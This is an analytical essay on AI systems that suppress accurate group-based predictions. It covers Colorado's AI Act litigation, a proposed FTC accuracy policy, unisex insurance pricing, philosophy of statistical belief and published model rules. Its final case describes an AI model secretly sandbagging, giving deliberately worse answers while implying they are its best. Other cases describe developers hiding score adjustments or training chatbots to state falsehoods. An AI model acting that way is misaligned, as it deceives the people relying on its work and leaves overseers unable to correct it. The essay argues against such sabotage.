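Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205 in 2024. Unlike the state's 2021 insurance act, it covered AI systems used for many kinds of important decisions, including hiring. It would have required companies that built or used such systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" against protected groups.

xAI, which makes the Grok language model, sued to block Colorado's AI Act on 9 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes xAI's claim that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), xAI argued that the law violated free speech, burdened trade between states, was too vague and denied people equal protection. The equal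 protection claim relied partly on the law's exemption for discrimination intended to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. It argued that the law against discrimination would lead companies to discriminate, because they would have to monitor their systems' results by group, would always find some disparities, and would adjust the systems until the disparities disappeared. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) quotes the department's conclusion that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

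That description fits some methods for removing a signal, but not all. An insurer that equalises average prices by charging builders in group A less than builders in group B is calibrating by group. An insurer that averages the group out still needs data on past customers' groups, but it quotes every builder the same price. The department might object to that too, since in its complaint it criticises "demographic-conscious use of AI" in general.

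Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. The governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May, and Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) lists the requirements it dropped, including the duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and mandatory risk-management programmes. The new law mostly requires disclosure. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*, explains that a company must give notice when an automated system materially influences an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company must describe the system's role in plain language, and the person can ask how to correct inaccurate data but cannot demand that the company correct a score or prediction.

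The new law also applies to insurance, but a difference in price counts only if it is reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny someone's access to cover, or fundamentally alter it. An extra £220 a year for builders might not count, but a premium that a driver couldn't afford probably would.

The lawsuit is on hold. On 27 April a magistrate judge ordered xAI to ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The state's attorney general may not pursue any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also covers any law that replaced SB 24-205 in the same legislative session, so it applies to the new law. xAI had not asked for the injunction by 16 November.

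Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce on 26 October, said in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the final rules would not appear until shortly before 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. If the order stands, Colorado's attorney general will not yet be able to enforce the law on that date.

xAI may also have to rewrite its case. National Law Review (2026) argues that many of its claims are now moot, because the new law has no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. No court has decided whether a state may require AI companies to suppress an accurate prediction.

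### How the FTC reasons from accuracy to deception

The FTC published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* in July 2026 and took comments until the end of the month. It does not appear to have adopted a final version. A policy statement explains how an agency intends to apply a law, and courts do not have to follow it.

Two law-firm accounts, Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) and Inside Privacy (2026), give roughly the following reasoning.

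1. AI companies tell customers, in their marketing and by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer that technology and resources allow.
2. Reasonable customers therefore expect the systems to have that aim.
3. A company that designs a system to pursue some other aim, and does not say so, leaves its customers with a false belief.
4. That belief affects whether and how people use the system.
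5. The company has therefore deceived them, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids.

A company's reason for steering its system makes no difference to this argument. The FTC warns, in a summary reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that a company may deceive customers even when it is trying to obey a state law. Its example is Colorado's "recently revised" act, so the FTC's objection did not end when the state dropped the duty of reasonable care. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC is concerned that developers who might be liable for discriminatory results when customers use their systems have a motive to change what those systems produce.

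Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that hallucinations, which are unintended false statements by language models, do not by themselves count as deception.

A company can also avoid deceiving people by telling them what it has done. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and the company would have to tell customers repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they ask for or would otherwise expect.

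The FTC (2026) also argues that federal law overrides a state law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. This is the weakest part of its argument, because if disclosure prevents the deception, a company can usually obey both laws by changing its system and disclosing the change. The laws would plainly conflict only if the state forbade that disclosure, whereas Colorado's new law requires companies to disclose more. The FTC could still argue that such state laws obstruct some broader federal purpose, but that claim needs more support than the theory of deception provides.

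### Whose expectations?

Free Press (2026), an American group that campaigns on media policy, pointed out in its comment that the FTC would still have to show a material misrepresentation or omission likely to mislead customers acting reasonably. The agency's earlier AI cases involved specific false claims about what a product could do. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the FTC has not identified a deceived consumer. It compares the proposal to the agency's 1978 attempt to limit sugary food advertisements on children's television, which ended with Congress restricting the agency's powers.

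Expectations vary greatly between products. Someone who asks a chatbot how long women live presumably expects the correct figure. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants also expects good predictions, but expects the software to obey employment law too. If the developer removes a signal that the law forbids, the employer gets what a reasonable buyer would want. The FTC's second premise is therefore much more convincing for chatbots than for software that makes or guides regulated decisions.

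Civil liberties groups raise a different objection. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. EFF also filed a joint comment with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future (2026). Civil rights groups also want the FTC to withdraw its AI policy statement (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200*, 2026).

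The FTC can reply that it would judge only whether a company's product matches its promises, as it does with any other advertised product. That reply works when internal documents show that the company deliberately made its system give answers the company believed were false, but less well when they show only that it retrained the system to be "fairer". To prove that the retraining reduced accuracy, the agency would need to know the accurate answer. It could look up life expectancy in official tables, but no such table exists for whether a policy is racist, so a federal agency would be choosing the right answer.

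Supporters of the proposal are right, though, that users can't easily detect steering, because they see only the answer they get and not the one the system would otherwise have given. A company that advertises a neutral assistant and secretly makes it avoid inconvenient facts is exploiting that ignorance, whichever side the facts favour. Inside Privacy lists changes made under political or public pressure among the FTC's examples. Nothing in the reasoning exempts pressure from the federal government, so a developer that quietly adjusted its answers to please the White House would also be deceiving its users.

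### What it means for a decision to be accurate

The executive order and the FTC both refer to accurate or truthful outputs, but an AI system can produce at least two kinds of output. "Women live longer than men on average" is a true statement about the world. "Your premium is £500" is an offer, which may be unwise, unfair or unlawful but cannot be false.

When people call a price inaccurate, as when an insurer undercharges young men, they mean that it misses a target someone has chosen, usually the customer's expected claim cost. Under American insurance law, the target is generally expected losses and expenses, while EU law requires a target that leaves out the customer's sex. A price that matches the EU target exactly will still miss expected cost, so accuracy is lost without anyone lying.

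Suppressing a pattern can still involve a false statement, either about the prediction behind a decision or about the decision itself. A system misreports the risk if it reports that a driver has a 5% chance of a crash when its best estimate is 10%. An insurer that sells a unisex policy with the slogan "a price based only on your own risk" is misleading its customers, even though every price is lawful.

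Whether adjusting a score misleads anyone depends on how the developer describes the score. Suppose hiring software gives an applicant a 70. If the developer defines the score as the estimated percentage chance that the applicant will stay for a year, it is a statement about the applicant, and changing it to 75 for reasons unrelated to that chance makes it false. But 75 may be correct if the developer defines the score as a ranking under the employer's hiring policy, which includes several aims, because the score is then part of a decision. An outsider can't tell from the number alone which definition applies.

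### Believing, saying and acting

An organisation that has to ignore a group difference can ignore it in what it believes, says or does. A life insurer has good reason to ignore it only in what it does.

Suppose an insurer sells lifetime annuities to 65-year-olds, and the men can expect to live another 19 years and the women another 22. Ignoring interest and overheads, £100,000 of savings would buy a man £5,263 a year and a woman £4,545. Under a unisex rule, with equal numbers of men and women, everyone would get £4,878.

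The insurer still has to know about the difference. If 1,000 women each pay £100,000 and receive £4,878 a year, they will collect about £107 million from £100 million of savings. A thousand men on the same terms will collect about £93 million. An insurer that removed sex from all its calculations would not notice that it was running out of money as the share of women among its customers rose.

If the insurer uses an AI system for all this work, it can test the separation directly. When asked whether women live longer, the system should answer that they do, by about three years among these customers. It should quote £4,878 whether the tester enters the applicant as a man or a woman. It should use sex again when calculating how much money to set aside. If the system passes the second test but fails the first, the suppression has removed information that it didn't need to remove.

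Some philosophers think that even an accurate belief about a group can be harmful or wrong to hold. Tamar Szabó Gendler, in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011), discusses the historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at a Washington club in 1995 when a woman took him for an attendant and asked him to fetch her coat. Franklin was Black, as were many of the club's staff but few of its members, so her guess had some statistical support. Gendler argues that people in a society divided by race must either ignore such base rates and lose information, or absorb them and work to stop the associations from distorting how they see individuals.

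In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu makes the stronger claim that people can wrong one another through what they believe, even if they never act on it. In one of Basu's examples, a waiter learns that Black diners tip less on average and concludes that a particular Black diner will leave a small tip. Even if the prediction comes true, Basu thinks the diner can reasonably object to it. One explanation, known as moral encroachment, is that a belief needs more evidence when being mistaken would wrong someone.

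Critics explain the fault differently. Georgi Gardiner argued in 2018 that a belief that fits the evidence does not wrong anyone, and that people in such examples have usually reasoned badly. If 60% of a group tip below average, the waiter has evidence that this diner probably will, but not enough to conclude that he will. Jessie Munton (2019) agrees that an accurate statistical belief can be flawed, but thinks the flaw is applying the statistic beyond the conditions in which it holds. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger (2018) distinguishes thinking something highly probable from accepting it, or treating it as settled. The woman at the club might have been right that Franklin was probably an attendant, but she could have asked instead of assuming.

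The critics seem right that these examples combine a statistic with an unsupported conclusion about one person. Basu can reply that a waiter who believed only that the diner would probably tip badly might still give offence. Even if that reply succeeds, the annuity insurer need not ignore the fact that women live longer, because a reserve for thousands of customers is not a judgement about any one of them. A quote does concern one woman, but the insurer can arrive at £4,878 without estimating how long she in particular will live.

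Telling people or a language model not to use a fact they can see may not work. An employer's staff, for example, may still be influenced by an applicant's sex if it appears on their screen. An organisation that cannot reliably prevent this may have to withhold the fact from whoever makes the decision. The insurer can show customers' sex to the people or software that set reserves but not to those that produce quotes.

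### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their language models should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec several times in 2025, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both documents are relevant to the difference between leaving a fact out of a decision and denying it, though neither has a section about insurance.

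Under the Model Spec, a model should not steer users towards its own agenda, whether by hiding or selectively emphasising relevant facts. By default, it should not change the accuracy or quality of its answers because of someone's race, sex, religion or similar details. If there is a good reason to treat people differently, it should state that reason. This rule concerns how the model treats the person it is answering or deciding about, so it does not stop the model from reporting a difference between groups.

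Anthropic puts more weight on honesty as a trait of the model. Claude should not sincerely assert what it believes to be false, or create false impressions through misleading emphasis or technically true statements. It may withhold information, for instance because a business using it has told it not to discuss life expectancy, but if it does answer, it should answer truthfully. The constitution also says that businesses cannot use Claude to illegally discriminate against the users it serves.

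Under both documents, the annuity system's operator may tell it to quote one price for both sexes, and the system should follow that instruction without pretending that men and women live equally long.

OpenAI and Anthropic also agree that a model should not secretly do worse work because it objects to a task, though their rules differ. OpenAI tells its models not to adopt goals beyond those their instructions imply, and specifically rules out enforcing the law or morality as a goal. Anthropic gives Claude more room to refuse on moral grounds but requires it to be open about refusing. Claude may decline part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should not present deliberately poor work as its best.

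These describe what the companies want, and their models may behave differently. In the hiring experiments described earlier, a model's decisions sometimes changed with the name on a CV, though its stated reasoning never mentioned race or sex. A published rule still helps outsiders because they can test the model against it.

### Six marks of justified suppression

A lawful unisex model and a sabotaged one can be identical, as in the earlier hypothetical about two insurers. Telling them apart requires evidence of how the limit got into the model and what people knew about it.

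The table lists six signs for telling justified suppression from sabotage, based on the insurance cases, the FTC dispute and the companies' rules. No statute or regulator uses this combined list.

| Mark | What it requires | How a firm could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate authority | Someone entitled to direct the system chose the limit | An engineer adds it without permission |
| Stated reason | The reason explains why this signal should not affect this decision | Managers say only that the model should be "fair" |
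| Disclosure | Nobody has to rely on a false account of what the system does | An advert describes a unisex price as "based only on your own risk" |
| Limited scope | The limit covers the decision it was meant for and nothing else | A rule for quotes also distorts the reserves |
| Measured cost | Someone compares the errors, and who bears them, with and without the signal | The firm reports that the gap between groups narrowed, but not whose premiums rose |
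| Openness to checking | Someone other than the builder can test whether the limit works and what it costs | The developer refuses to let anyone test the system |

Two of these marks, authority and disclosure, separate suppression from sabotage, so if either is missing, the system may have been sabotaged. The other four help show whether an authorised and disclosed limit is also a good one. Failing one of those four is not sabotage, though it may be careless, as when an insurer obeys a ban without measuring its cost.

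A large loss of accuracy is not by itself evidence of sabotage. When Congress barred health insurers from basing prices on existing illness, it openly and deliberately took away perhaps their best predictor of costs. A saboteur might prefer a small loss because it is less likely to be investigated.

Authority is often the hardest mark to judge. The lawsuit over SB 24-205 is largely about authority, since xAI and the Justice Department deny that Colorado may give such orders at all. Until a court decides, a company that follows a state law in good faith is obeying the body that appears entitled to direct it. If the court strikes the law down, the company should remove the limit, but its earlier compliance will have been a mistake rather than sabotage, provided it was honest with its customers.

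Legal power is also not quite the same as legitimate authority. A government might have the power to order a chatbot to deny that a famine was happening. Such an order would fail on the stated reason, and it could achieve its purpose only if users did not know about it, because a false answer works only on people who believe it. A useful check on any proposed limit is whether it would still work if users knew about it. A unisex rule works just as well when every customer knows about it.

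Meeting one mark can make it harder to meet another. An insurer that asked for genetic test results to measure the cost of ignoring them could defeat the purpose of the ban. A regulator could instead estimate the cost from anonymous medical research, though less precisely. A firm that falls short on one mark should be able to name the other aim that made this necessary.

### Four cases

The first case is a car insurer that follows the EU's unisex rule. The EU's legislature and courts imposed the rule, and their publicly stated reason is equal treatment of men and women. The rule is narrow, covering quotes but not reserves. The insurer can measure the rule's cost, and a regulator can check the quotes by changing the sex on an application. Someone who thinks the rule is a mistake, because it makes young women pay for young men's crashes, has a reason to change the law but not to accuse the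 insurer's engineers of damaging the model.

If the insurer also told young women in an advert that their premiums reflected their own risk as accurately as its data allowed, it would be deceiving them. It could fix this by correcting the advert, without changing the model.

In the second case, a developer trains a chatbot to say that men and women have the same life expectancy, because it fears that the truth will encourage discrimination. The FTC's reasoning fits this case well. The user wants a fact, the developer knows the answer is false, and the user cannot see that anyone interfered. A man planning his pension might rely on the chatbot's answer and save the wrong amount.

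A general warning that the chatbot "prioritises equality" would not help him much, because he would not know which answers were false. It would be better for the developer to have the chatbot either give the figures and explain that they describe averages, or decline to answer, since neither involves a false statement.

A chatbot can also deny a real difference by accident. In the experiments on difference awareness, instructions against bias made language models give wrong answers to factual questions about groups. An employer that adds such an instruction to make hiring fairer, without realising that it affects other answers, has made the instruction too broad in scope but has not been dishonest. Once tests reveal the side effect, the error is harder to call an accident. A company that knows the system gives these false answers and still advertises it as accurate is deceiving people.

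The third case is a hiring tool. The developer tells employers that its scores measure only predicted job performance, but it secretly adds five points for applicants from one group. An applicant with a score of 72 then appears as 77 and ranks above another with 75. The employer believes it is interviewing the candidate with the higher predicted performance, and the applicant with 75 has no way to discover why she lost her place.

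This tool fails on both authority and disclosure, even if the developer's motive was good. Disclosure alone would probably not make it lawful in the United States, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting the results of employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Justice Department's complaint about "demographic calibration" accurately describes this tool.

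The developer might have had good reason to worry that the group's scores were too low, perhaps because the tool had learned from biased performance reviews (label bias). In that case, the developer should tell the employers, find a better way to measure performance and retrain the tool. If the reviews were biased, the new scores would be more accurate as well as fairer, and the developer could show employers the evidence. Secretly adding five points to every score in the group would help some people whom the reviews had judged correctly and might still leave other people's scores too low.

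In the last case, an AI model receives a legitimate task from people entitled to assign it, disapproves of the task, and deliberately gives less accurate answers while implying that they are its best. Researchers call this sandbagging. It is sabotage even if the errors are small, because no one authorised the loss of accuracy and the people relying on the work do not know about it.

The model's disapproval could be justified. Perhaps the managers want a pricing system that exploits grieving customers, and a decent employee would refuse to build it. But an employee can refuse openly, and so can a model. If the model refuses openly, the managers can give the work to another system, so secretly spoiling the work might sometimes protect customers better. But a model willing to do this would also do it when its moral judgement was wrong, and nobody would know to correct it.

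Secret underperformance also damages the evidence people need to judge every other kind of suppression. An insurer that compares two models to measure how much accuracy it loses by ignoring sex assumes that each performs as well as it can with the information it has. If one secretly underperforms, the insurer will mismeasure the loss. It may then abandon a reasonable limit because the limit seems to reduce accuracy too much, or keep a harmful one because it seems not to reduce accuracy at all.
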